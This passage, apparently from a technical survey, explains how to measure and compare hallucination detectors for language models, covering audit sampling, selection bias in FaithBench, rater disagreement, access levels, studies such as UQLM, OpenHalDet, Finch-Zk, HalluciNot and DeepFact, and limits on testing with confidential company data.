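The precision is 120/200, or 60%. The estimated sensitivity is 600 / (600 + 180), or 77%.

The sensitivity estimate is imprecise mainly because the audit found only 4 hallucinations in 200 unflagged answers. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.55% to 5.0%, or between 49 and 454 missed hallucinations among the 9,000, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 57% to 92%. Uncertainty about the flagged answers alone would give a range of only 75% to 79%.

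Each hallucination that people find among the unflagged answers stands for 45 in the full set, compared with 5 for each one they find among the flagged answers. Misses are also rare, at one in every 50 unflagged answers checked. To reduce the uncertainty from misses to about ±5 points, people would have to check about 1,900 unflagged answers, and they would find fewer than 40 hallucinations. Even if they found no misses in 200 unflagged answers, 1.5% of all unflagged answers could still be hallucinations, which would mean about 134 misses and a sensitivity of 82%.

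Checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers measures precision well but sensitivity poorly. A simple random sample of 400 answers would estimate sensitivity slightly better, because about 360 of them would be unflagged.

If a detector returns a score, an evaluator can use it to reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 135 of the 180 misses are among the 1,000 unflagged answers with the highest scores, and the other 45 are among the remaining 8,000. If the evaluator draws a little over a third of the sample from the high-scoring group and weights the results by group size, they can estimate the number of misses as precisely as with a simple random sample of the unflagged answers, using about 44% fewer labels. People must still check some low-scoring answers, because that group contains the misses with the lowest scores. An LLM judge's verdicts could be used to group the unflagged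 answers in the same way.

Auditors' false alarms lower the detector's measured sensitivity, just as a judge's do. If auditors wrongly call 1% of the sound, unflagged answers hallucinations, the measured sensitivity falls from 77% to 69%. A second person should therefore check every unflagged answer that an auditor calls a hallucination, which takes little time when there are only a few.

### Comparing two detectors on their disagreements

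Choosing between two detectors can take far fewer labels than measuring either one. When two yes/no detectors give the same verdict on an answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the answer adds the same amount to both accuracies and cancels out of the difference. Across *N* answers,

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = (disagreements where A is right − disagreements where B is right) / *N*.

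Suppose detectors A and B disagree on 600 of 10,000 answers. People check a random 200 of those 600 and find that A is right on 120 and B on 80. Scaled up to all 600, A is right on about 360 and B on about 240, so A is more accurate by 120/10,000, or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 0.3 to 2.0 points. A random sample of all the answers would need to contain about 3,300 to include 200 disagreements.

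The same cancellation works for the number of hallucinations each detector catches and for its number of false alarms, so the 200 labels can also show which detector has higher sensitivity and which has higher specificity. The disagreements don't reveal the total number of hallucinations, which is needed to calculate the size of the gap in sensitivity. They also don't reveal either detector's overall accuracy, because both could be wrong on any of the 9,400 answers where they agree.

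### Why scores on FaithBench are near 50%

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) chose summaries for human labelling largely because detectors disagreed about them. They ran five detectors on ten language models' summaries of news and other passages: True-NLI, TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They kept passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing unsuitable passages, they had 750 summaries with human labels.

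The best detector on FaithBench reached a balanced accuracy of 62%, and most were close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that detectors have much room to improve.

Part of the result follows from how the answers were selected. Suppose two detectors are each 95% accurate and make independent errors. They disagree on 9.5% of answers, and on those answers each is right half the time. A benchmark made only of their disagreements would make two very good detectors look no better than chance. If five detectors don't all agree on an answer, between one and four of them are right, so their average accuracy on such answers must be between 20% and 80%.

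Four of the five detectors used for selection appear in the published results, with balanced accuracies between 51% and 56%. RAGAS using GPT-4o scored highest, but it was not used for selection, so comparing it with those four is not quite fair. AlignScore and MiniCheck were not used for selection either, yet they scored only 50% to 55%, so the summaries are probably hard for other detectors as well.

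Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to challenging samples. The same limit applies to later work that uses FaithBench as a benchmark, such as Ludwick and Hsiao's comparison of consistency tests. About two thirds of the FaithBench summaries count as hallucinated, so precision measured on them would not carry over to ordinary use either.

A human audit of only disputed summaries can be enough to compare any two of the five detectors. Every summary on which the two disagree is in the disputed pool, so a random sample from that pool, reported with the pool's size, would show which detector is more accurate overall. But Bao and colleagues chose the passages with the most disputed summaries, which do not give a random sample of the pool.

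### When the auditors disagree

The FaithBench annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, often disagreed at first. In some cases their agreement was no better than chance, but it rose a lot after they discussed their differences. They had two labels for borderline cases. "Benign" meant a clear addition that a reader would accept, and "questionable" meant that the verdict could depend on who was judging. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.75 for clearly consistent and clearly bad summaries, but 0.58 when questionable summaries were included as a separate class.

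When raters disagree, the usual remedy is to treat the majority vote as the gold label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this can lead to selecting the wrong LLM judge. They are concerned with items for which a single rater finds more than one verdict reasonable. If the instructions allow only one answer, the rater has to pick, and people and language models may pick differently.

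For example, a source might say that most of a company's board supported a plan, while the summary says that "the board" supported it. Suppose 30% of raters call this a hallucination, 30% call it sound and 40% think either verdict is reasonable. If everyone in the last group picks "sound", that verdict wins by 70% to 30%. A judge whose ratings split the same way, but who picks "hallucination" in unclear cases, would give the opposite verdict and appear wrong.

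Guerdan and colleagues compared this standard method with one that asks raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Across nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, judges chosen with the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the alternative. In one example on toxic comments, from a version with eight models, the standard method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, although Mistral Small was the best.

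But the "actual" ranking depends on an assumption. The existing datasets contained only single verdicts from people, so Guerdan and colleagues did not know which other verdicts those people would have accepted. They simulated the missing verdicts using a range of values taken from the language models' behaviour. The 31% therefore shows how bad the standard method could be, but nobody has measured how bad it is with real raters.

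They first recommend writing instructions that settle unclear cases, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and saying when to use it. If that is impossible, raters should mark every verdict they find reasonable. For an existing dataset of single verdicts, collecting both a single verdict and all reasonable verdicts on about 100 items worked nearly as well in their tests as collecting both for every item. An evaluator who has only single verdicts should compare the judge with the full spread of human votes, since a majority vote hides how divided the raters were.

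An auditor of detectors can similarly report the sensitivity twice, counting unclear cases first as hallucinations and then as sound. If two of the four misses in the audit above were unclear, the estimated sensitivity would be 77% by the first count and 87% by the second. Checking more answers would not close that gap, because it comes from the definition of a hallucination.

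## Comparing detectors when the model returns only text

A company that pays to use a language model through an API may receive only text, which rules out many detectors and makes others expensive. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis (2026) reviewed 50 studies of detectors that work without a supplied source document. They found that 34 of the studies used only text, and they think this is probably because the strongest commercial models are available mainly through APIs.

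### Three levels of access

Text-only access is the black-box setting. Grey-box access adds the probability the generator assigned to each token (a word or word piece). White-box access also adds internal states, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Someone with white-box access can run every detector in the table.

| Access needed | Detector | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Verbalised confidence | Asks the generator how sure it is, from 0 to 1 |
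| Text | SelfCheckGPT | Samples more answers and checks whether they support the first |
| Text | Lexical similarity | Measures how many words the sampled answers share |
| Text | LLM judge | Asks a model whether the answer is correct |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity | Averages how improbable the answer's tokens were |
| Token probabilities | Minimum token probability | Uses only the least likely token |
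| Token probabilities | Self-evaluation | Asks the generator to grade its answer and reads the probability of "false" |
| Token probabilities | LN-Entropy | Averages the improbability of several sampled answers |
| Token probabilities | SAR | Does the same, but takes account of how similar the samples are |
| Internal states | SAPLMA, MIND, PRISM | Train a classifier (a probe) to recognise hallucinations from the states |
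| Internal states | Semantic entropy probe | Estimates from one answer's states how much further answers would vary |
| Internal states | ICR Probe | Tracks how the states change from layer to layer |
| Internal states | HaloScope | Finds a pattern in the states that seems to mark hallucinations, then trains a classifier on it |
| Internal states | CCS | Looks for a pattern that gives opposite verdicts on contrasting versions of a text |
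| Internal states | Eigenscore | Measures how far the states of several sampled answers spread out |

Semantic Entropy has two versions. The text-only version counts how many sampled answers share each meaning, and the other weights the answers by their probabilities. Some researchers call any detector that needs token probabilities "white-box", so the label alone doesn't show what access a detector needs.

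### The UQLM study

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) of CVS Health compared ten scorers in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* and released them as a Python toolkit called UQLM. They took 1,000 questions from each of six sets and had two generators, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, answer every question 16 times, for a total of 96,000 answers per generator. The scorers graded the first answer to each question, and the other 15 were used for comparison.

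Six of the scorers need only text: exact matching, a check for contradictions, Semantic Entropy and three measures of text similarity. Two use token probabilities, and two are LLM judges. The researchers could test the two probability-based scorers only on Gemini's answers because their access to GPT-3.5 did not include token probabilities.

The next table gives F1 on Gemini's answers in the version from April 2025. F1 here measures how well a scorer picks out correct answers, not hallucinations.

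| Question set | Best text-only scorer | Best token-probability scorer | Better of two judges | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (multiple choice) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open (short text) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (short text) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
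| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The scores in different rows are not comparable, because F1 depends on the share of answers that were correct. Gemini got about 70% of the SVAMP questions right, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82, well above the judge's 0.60.

The ranking of the individual scorers varied by dataset. Minimum token probability did very well on NQ-Open but ranked near the bottom on GSM8K. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the answers' meanings, did very well on AI2-ARC but poorly on PopQA. Semantic Entropy and the contradiction check were the most dependable text-only scorers, and one or the other was the best of that group in every row.

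Bouchard and Chauhan recommend tuning a weighted combination of scorers for each use. In the table, the combination beats the best single scorer only on GSM8K, but in a later version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, which tested four generators, it had the highest AUROC in 18 of 24 cases. Tuning the weights requires graded answers, which an evaluator without labels does not have. The April version used about 800 per question set.

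### OpenHalDet: the same answers for every detector

*OpenHalDet* tested 16 detectors from all three levels of access on 17 datasets, which include questions, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. Four open models wrote the answers. For each question, the study stored one main answer, five more samples, the token probabilities and the internal states for all the detectors to use. It excluded refusals and used GPT-4o-mini to label the main answers.

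This table gives the detector with the highest average AUROC at each level.

| Generator | Text only | Token probabilities | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 (SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore version) | 0.68 (LN-Entropy) | 0.75 (MIND) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 (SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore version) | 0.73 (Perplexity) | 0.78 (SAPLMA) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.62 (SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version) | 0.72 (Self-evaluation) | 0.76 (SAPLMA) |
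| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 (Lexical similarity) | 0.71 (Self-evaluation) | 0.76 (MIND) |

More access to the model raised the best detector score but not the typical one. On the two Llama models, the averages for the three groups of detectors were within 0.015 of each other. On the Qwen models, however, the text-only group averaged 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the other two.

Five of the internal-state detectors (SAPLMA, MIND, PRISM, the semantic entropy probe and ICR Probe) also had the advantage of training on GPT-4o-mini's labels for 60% of each dataset, and the team used the same labels to tune HaloScope. The text-only detectors used no labels. Eigenscore, which does not train on labels, and CCS, which uses them only to decide whether a high or low score means "hallucination", both did worse than the best text-only detector on all four generators. The best probes may therefore lead largely because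 they trained on labels, and earlier work found that such probes can fail on a new dataset.

The UQLM study and *OpenHalDet* rank two detectors in opposite order on SVAMP. Semantic Entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 in the UQLM study but between 0.50 and 0.69 in *OpenHalDet*. Asking the generator to grade its own answer gave an AUROC of 0.51 in the UQLM study and between 0.73 and 1.00 in *OpenHalDet*.

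The studies differ in their generators, prompts and number of samples, and in how they calculate both scores. OpenHalDet's Semantic Entropy weights each sampled answer by its total probability, while the UQLM version counts answers. With OpenHalDet's weighting, a log-probability gap of 5, which is small for long answers, gives the less likely answer less than 1% of the other's weight. One sample can then outweigh the rest and keep the score near zero even if the samples disagree.

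Low scores in OpenHalDet are also less informative than they look. OpenHalDet used the test answers to choose the direction of each detector's score, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5. On the programming set HumanEval, the test for Llama 3.2 3B had only 33 answers, and the published scores are consistent with 10 answers having one label and 23 the other. On a test that small, a detector that guessed at random would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 once its direction was chosen this way. Some other tests must also have been small. All the HotpotQA scores for Qwen3 8B are multiples of 1/128, which implies between 16 and 65 test answers, compared with 996 for Llama 3.2 3B.

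*OpenHalDet* lists several limits besides its automatic labels. It simplified some detectors to run them on every task. Its confidence intervals account only for variation from the choice of test answers, not from generating, labelling or training again. It also tested no closed models behind an API, although people need text-only detectors most for those models.

### An open model as a stand-in

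To compare all three levels of access, an evaluator has to use an open model and assume that the results carry over to the closed one. OpenHalDet's extra tests on Llama 3.3 70B, which cover seven of the datasets, give reason to doubt that assumption. The table shows the average AUROCs of two text-only detectors on those seven datasets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore version | 0.74 | 0.67 |
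| Verbalised confidence | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Sampling more answers worked better than asking the model how sure it was on the 8B model, but worse on the 70B model. Because the order of two detectors can change between models from the same developer, a small open model is a weak guide to a much larger closed one. Evaluators can use the small model to discard detectors that fail badly, but they should compare the remaining ones on the closed model's own answers.

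### Paying for every sample

Text-only access also affects how long a detector takes to run. *OpenHalDet* timed detectors on up to 100 questions from each of four datasets, using Llama 3.2 3B. The AUROCs below are averages over all 17 datasets.

| Detector | Access | Extra answers per question | Seconds per 100 questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | Text | 1 (very short) | 11 | 0.58 |
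| Lexical similarity | Text | 5 | 435 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore version | Text | 5 | 444 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| SAPLMA | Internal states | 0 | 4.6 | 0.75 |

Perplexity scored within 0.03 of the best text-only detector and took about a hundredth of the time. An evaluator who sees only text has to choose between a fast detector that is not much better than guessing and a slow one. The timings depend on the hardware and on what each measurement includes. SAR, for example, is listed at 5.1 seconds but needs five extra answers, so that time probably excludes generating them.

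With a rented model, each extra answer also costs money. A fair comparison should report the number of calls and tokens used per checked answer and the price at the time. It should also give competing detectors the same budget, since a detector with 15 samples may beat one with three only because it has more samples. Even a large budget may not help if the sampled answers barely vary. The later version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* reports that scorers based on contradictions and shared meaning lose their effectiveness in that case.

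### When the provider changes the model

A provider can replace the model behind an API between two runs, sometimes without changing the model's name. Human labels for stored answers remain valid, but new samples no longer come from the model that wrote them.

Sampling from a newer model than the one that produced the stored answers can make a sampling-based detector look better or worse than it is. Suppose the old model always gave the same wrong answer to a question. Its own samples would have agreed with that answer, and the detector would have missed the error. If the new model answers correctly, its samples contradict the stored answer, and the detector appears to catch the hallucination. If the old model was right and the new one is wrong, the detector flags a correct answer.

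An evaluator can avoid this by collecting the extra samples at the same time as the main answer and storing them all, as the OpenHalDet team did. The report should give the model's exact version, the dates and the sampling settings. Sending the same prompts at the start and end of the test can reveal a large change in the model, though ordinary variation between samples can hide a small one.

### Finch-Zk and the danger of circular labels

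One model's samples can all repeat the same mistake, so some detectors ask other models as well. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, describe a text-only detector of this kind called Finch-Zk. They work at Amazon Web Services. Finch-Zk has four steps:

1. It rewords the question in several ways and sends the versions to several models.
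2. It splits the answer under test into sentences.
3. An LLM judge compares each sentence with each sampled answer and scores it 0 if the sample supports it, 0.5 if the sample does not settle the matter and 1 if the sample contradicts it.
4. It takes a weighted average of each sentence's scores, and flags the whole answer if any sentence's average is high enough.

In one example, a model wrote that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. Finch-Zk flagged that sentence, one of 11 in the answer, and corrected the university to Brandeis.

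Checking every sentence against every sample is expensive. On graduate-level science questions from GPQA-diamond, an answer from Claude 4 Sonnet cost about 1 cent, and checking it against ten samples cost 35 cents. At those rates, 10,000 answers cost $96 and checking them costs almost $3,500. Using three samples and a single judge query for all the sentences lowered the cost of the check to about 8 cents per answer.

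Goel and colleagues tested detection on 847 answers with human labels, so the test did not depend on agreement between models. Finch-Zk reached an F1 of 0.651 for whole answers, compared with 0.620 for SelfCheckGPT. When Finch-Zk sampled from a single model, its F1 fell to 0.620, the same as SelfCheckGPT's. Switching the judge to Llama 4 Scout had a larger effect, raising F1 to 0.763.

Replacing human labels with a panel of models, and calling an answer a hallucination when the panel contradicts it, would ruin a test of a detector like Finch-Zk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations. The panel contradicts 40 of them but makes the same mistakes as the other 60, and it also contradicts 30 sound answers. A cross-model detector that uses the same panel flags exactly those 70 answers. A second detector, which checks answers against documents, catches 90 of the hallucinations, including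 36 of the 40 that the panel contradicts. It also wrongly flags 10 sound answers that the panel accepts.

| Detector | True sensitivity | True precision | Sensitivity on panel labels | Precision on panel labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model agreement | 40% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Document check | 90% | 90% | 51% | 36% |

The panel's labels make the worse detector look perfect and the better one look poor. Drawing fresh samples from the same models would lower the perfect score a little, but the new score would mainly measure how often the panel repeats its own verdicts. Using different models for the labels helps only as far as their mistakes differ. Santilli and colleagues proved that any bias shared by a detector and its label source distorts AUROC rankings.

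The Finch-Zk paper has a milder form of this problem. Finch-Zk can also rewrite answers to remove the errors it finds, and Goel and colleagues graded the rewritten answers to the 198 GPQA-diamond questions in three ways. The table shows the share of answers judged correct before and after rewriting.

| Grading method | Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Final choice matches the stored answer | 71.7% → 75.8% | 68.2% → 76.8% |
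| LLM judge with the stored explanation | 50.0% → 59.1% | 42.9% → 90.9% |
| Finch-Zk's own judge | 69.7% → 80.3% | 63.1% → 92.4% |

Finch-Zk rewrites answers to agree better with the samples, and its own judge then measures that agreement. That judge accepted 183 of the rewritten Llama answers, but only 152 rewritten answers chose the right option, so at least 31 passed with the wrong choice, unless the program that matched the choices missed some correct ones. Circular grading can't fully explain the gap, because the judge that had the stored explanations accepted 180.

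To address the worry about circular grading, Goel and colleagues had three annotators compare original and rewritten answers to 50 other questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the rewritten answer in 42 cases. But the rewritten answers were about 50% longer, and the annotators praised their detail as well as their accuracy, so this preference doesn't measure how many errors Finch-Zk removed.

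## Testing on company data that cannot be published

Most published tests of detectors use public questions and answers, so outsiders can rerun them. A company that tests a detector on its own contracts or support tickets usually can't let outsiders repeat the test. The data may be confidential, only employees may know the right answers, a supplier's contract may restrict publication, or the company may not want to reveal its failure rate. These obstacles often occur together but have different remedies.

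### Data that may not leave the company

An outside LLM judge has to read the answers it grades and usually the source documents too. Cloud contracts tend to allow this but leave the customer legally responsible for it. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) service terms, updated on 11 May 2026, require customers who process personal data to provide "legally adequate privacy notices" and obtain any necessary consent. Standard European contract clauses also apply when personal data covered by EU law goes to a country that the European Commission does not recognise as protecting it adequately. AWS tells customers not to process sensitive data with preview services unless it has told them otherwise.

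A company that has promised its clients to keep their data in one country has to find out where the judge runs as well as where its files are stored, because a cloud provider's promise about storage may not cover processing. In its service terms of December 2025, since replaced, Google Cloud let customers of certain services choose a region and promised to store their data at rest only there, apart from copies elsewhere in the same country. For a list of services with generative features, AWS reserves the right to process text in whichever of its regions suits best.

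A company can avoid these problems by running an open model on its own machines, but that model may be a weaker judge, as the small open models were in the Helsinki audit.

### Facts that only employees can check

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a customer that the firm waives late fees for charities. Everyone in the billing department knows this, but it appears neither in the documents the chatbot retrieved nor on the public web. A judge that has only those documents will mark the statement as unsupported, and one that relies on general knowledge cannot verify it.

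A language model can draft reference answers from company documents, but people who know the business still have to check them. *Ground truth generation and review best practices for evaluating generative AI question-answering* recommends such drafts to save time, using Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders as its example. The guide also warns that the drafts don't replace subject experts, who must decide which questions matter to the business.

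The experts may not have a document to cite either. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) asked a physician what sources he would cite for his answers if he had to. He replied, "med school." If a company accepts only documented claims as sound, it will mark some correct answers like his as hallucinations. It could accept an employee's word instead, but then no outsider could check the labels.

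### HalluciNot and the missing label

Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUCINOT*, gave such facts a category of their own. They work at AIMon Labs, which sells hallucination detection, and they sort what a model writes into four kinds of statement:

- Context-based statements rest on the documents supplied with the question.
- Common-knowledge statements are widely known facts that the documents don't mention.
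- Enterprise-specific statements rest on an organisation's own knowledge and appear in neither place.
- Innocuous statements, such as "I'd be happy to help", make no factual claim.

The paper also introduces a detector, HDM-2, and a public dataset, HDM-Bench. To build the dataset, the team collected about 50,000 documents, including RAGTruth sources, web text and support tickets from Jira, a program for tracking tasks. A Gemma model wrote a question about each document. The team had other open models answer the questions and, in a substantial share of the prompts, told them to hallucinate subtly, so many of the errors are deliberate. DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, then labelled each sentence as supported by the context, supported by general knowledge, or hallucinated. People validated a subset.

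Nobody can test the enterprise-specific category with those three labels, because a true company fact that is missing from the document fits none of them. DeepSeek R1 also had no way to recognise such a fact. The Jira tickets don't help, because they are the supplied context, so a claim drawn from a ticket counts as context-based.

The released detector doesn't cover the category either. In *HDM-2*, the company's post announcing the model, Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues explain that only the enterprise version checks against enterprise knowledge. The paper's comparison table nevertheless lists this ability for HDM-2, while its experiments cover only context and common knowledge. In one of the post's examples, a hospital's chatbot states that the hospital has led its region in trial enrolments since 2020. Without those checks, HDM-2 gives the sentence a 79% probability of being a hallucination.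 The supplied text doesn't address the claim, but someone in the hospital's research office could quickly check it.

A company that wants to test this category has to build its own test set. Employees could write down true facts that appear in no document the chatbot sees, together with false versions in the same style, and check how often the detector flags each kind.

The published results on HDM-Bench also need correcting. The table shows the common-knowledge test scores reported by Paudel and colleagues alongside the recalculated scores, all in percent.

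| | GPT-4o, published | HDM-2, published | HDM-2, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 51.4 | 74.4 | about 55 |
| Precision | 68.4 | 74.8 | about 78 |
| F1 | 58.7 | 73.6 | about 64 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.1 | 71.7 | 71.7 |

HDM-2's published recall is 74.4%, identical to its accuracy. Averaging recall over both classes, weighted by their size, gives this result, whereas GPT-4o's figures are for one class only. The figures for GPT-4o and the other baselines imply that this class makes up 42% of the test. The last column uses that share, with HDM-2's accuracy and balanced accuracy, to recalculate HDM-2's scores for the same class. Averaging the recalculated scores over both classes reproduces the published precision and F1 to within about 0.2 points. The company's post treats GPT-4o's lower recall as a serious business risk because it means missed hallucinations, but the gap is about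 4 points instead of 23 when both models' recall is calculated for the same class.

The comparison behind this small lead favoured HDM-2, which had trained on other examples from HDM-Bench with labels from the same pipeline. GPT-4o had only a prompt, which instructed it to answer "Incorrect" for anything false, obscure or unlikely to be known. That instruction may be why GPT-4o did no better than guessing on TruthfulQA, where many true answers are obscure.

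### Contracts that restrict publication

Software companies restricted the publication of benchmark results long before language models. In 1983 the database researcher David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmark results without permission, and engineers still call such a term a DeWitt clause. *DeWitt Clause*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, quotes one for Google's Cloud Spanner database. The clause let customers run tests, but they could publish the results only with "Google's prior written consent" and after giving Google what it needed to repeat the tests.

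By contrast, section 1.8 of AWS's May 2026 terms lets customers run benchmarks, defined to include any comparative test or evaluation, and publish the results without asking permission. Customers must include "all information necessary to replicate such Benchmark" in any disclosure and also give it to AWS. They must also agree that AWS may test the customers' products and publish the results, even if the customers' own terms forbid it.

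The first condition is hard to meet for a company with confidential data. Suppose it uses its clients' contracts to test a judge hosted by AWS. Nobody can replicate that test without the contracts, so on a plain reading the company is not allowed to publish the result. It could run the same code on invented contracts and publish everything about that test. It would need to ask a lawyer whether it could then also publish the results from its clients' contracts.

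The rules for preview services are much stricter. AWS owns the customer's observations about a preview, lets the customer use them only for internal evaluation, and treats even the preview's existence as confidential. A company that tests a detector in preview should therefore not expect to publish its findings.

These are one provider's terms. A test that combines a generator, a judge and a detector from three suppliers has to satisfy three contracts, and the company can publish only what all three allow.

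### Commercial reasons, and who publishes instead

Companies have reasons to withhold poor test results even when no contract requires it. Paudel and colleagues list litigation, compliance problems and loss of trust among the consequences of hallucinations in business, and publishing a failure rate could bring on all of them. It also makes a company look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Norman and colleagues add that a firm that pays for a good set of expert test questions has little reason to share it when competitors could use it to improve their own models.

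Firms that sell detectors have a reason to publish. If five equally good vendors each ran a few comparisons and released only the ones they won, every published comparison would rank the vendor's own product first, even if every figure were accurate. A reader can't tell from a published comparison how many others the vendor ran.

### The Cleanlab comparison

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared five detectors for systems that answer from retrieved documents. One of them, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), is a product of the company Cleanlab. The paper lists Sardana's affiliation as San Jose State University, and its code is in Cleanlab's public repository.

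TLM prompts a language model to reflect on an answer, samples more answers to check whether they agree, and adds measures based on probabilities. Sardana compared it with a plain LLM judge using a five-point scale and three models trained to evaluate answers: Prometheus 2, Lynx from Patronus AI, and HHEM 2.1 from Vectara. All of them scored answers without a reference answer. Sardana then calculated AUROCs using existing labels of whether each answer was correct.

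| Dataset | Task | Best detectors |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Calculations from financial reports | TLM and the LLM judge |
| FinanceBench | Simpler questions on company filings | TLM and the LLM judge |
| ELI5 | Plain explanations of difficult ideas | Prometheus and TLM, neither very good |
| PubmedQA | Questions on medical abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Questions on Covid-19 research | TLM, then Prometheus and the LLM judge |
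| DROP | Counting and sorting facts from Wikipedia | TLM, then the LLM judge |

TLM is first or joint first on all six datasets. Some of Sardana's choices helped TLM's competitors. He added the question to HHEM's input because that improved its scores, and he adapted Prometheus's grading instructions to each dataset. He was right to leave Lynx out of the four datasets it had been trained on, but this means Lynx and TLM can be compared only on FinQA and ELI5.

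Other choices probably helped TLM. It and the LLM judge both ran on GPT-4o-mini, but TLM draws extra samples, and the paper doesn't report the cost or running time of either. HHEM measures whether an answer agrees with the supplied text, so when answers are labelled for correctness, its score suffers whenever an answer is faithful to the text but wrong. Four of the six datasets came from the HaluBench collection, and Sardana dropped the rest of that collection after finding many labelling errors in it. That is a good reason, but he doesn't report how the detectors did on the dropped datasets or how many errors he found. The paper also doesn't give the number of answers per dataset or any confidence intervals, so a narrow lead could be due to chance.

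Because the datasets are public and the code is available, an outsider can rerun the comparison, recalculate the AUROCs, and add a competitor or a baseline such as answer length. But a rerun tests whatever version of TLM Cleanlab offers at the time, which may differ from the one originally tested. An outsider also can't tell from the code which datasets or settings someone tried and abandoned. The best competitor changed from one dataset to the next, so a company still has to test the leading candidates on its own answers.

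### Amazon's audit of its own labels

Companies that rely on expert employees for labels need to know how often the experts are wrong. Amazon measured this for long research reports written by AI systems. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* summarizes the work, and *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

The team recruited specialists with PhD-level training, who posed questions in their own fields, and had AI systems write reports on those questions. Each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about and judged 40 claims from each as supported, inconclusive or contradicted. A quarter of the claims they saw were hidden tests with known answers. The team made most of these by inserting an error, such as a reversed cause and effect, into a real sentence.

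The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. The team then let AI fact-checkers challenge their verdicts in a procedure called audit-then-score:

1. A fact-checker judges every claim. Where it disagrees with the current label, it must submit evidence and a written argument.
2. An auditor, here the same specialist, compares that argument with the one behind the current label.
3. If the challenger's case is stronger, the label changes.
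4. Only then does the fact-checker get its score, against the revised labels.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

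The full benchmark of 944 claims from 20 reports took over 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim. The three audit rounds took only about a third of the experts' time.

The 60.8% and 90.9% figures don't apply to ordinary claims. Of the 143 hidden tests in this part of the benchmark, 120 were planted errors, whereas only 27% of the other claims were unsupported. Someone who rejected every claim in the hidden tests would have been right 84% of the time, counting both "inconclusive" and "contradicted" as rejections. The specialists scored low because they accepted many planted errors, so their score is little evidence of how often they rejected sound claims.

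Verdicts on the paper's hidden tests changed in proportions that match the first audit round. Specialists switched their verdicts in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the fact-checker was right, but in only 4 of the 23 cases where they were right and the fact-checker was wrong. They corrected none of the 16 mistakes that the fact-checker had also made, which is the usual limitation of checking only disagreements. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra time, because the specialists returned to the same claims several times and the study has no comparison group that looked twice without the fact-checker.

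Huang and colleagues then used the revised labels to compare fact-checkers. Their own DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1, was right on 83.4% of claims, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier research agent and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker. Judging from the published precision and recall figures, about 61% of the claims were labelled supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have been right more often than any of the traditional fact-checkers.

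The comparison gives DeepFact-Eval an advantage, because it was the challenger in two of the three audit rounds and so helped to revise the labels. Most of its competitors never had a turn, because the team skipped further rounds when none of them beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden tests. Giving each competitor one turn would have been fairer. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to the habits of whoever proposes them, and they plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

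A similar bias affects their results on other datasets. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after the team reviewed the cases where the fact-checker disagreed with the existing labels. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the score but not lower it, because it misses cases where the label and the fact-checker are both wrong.

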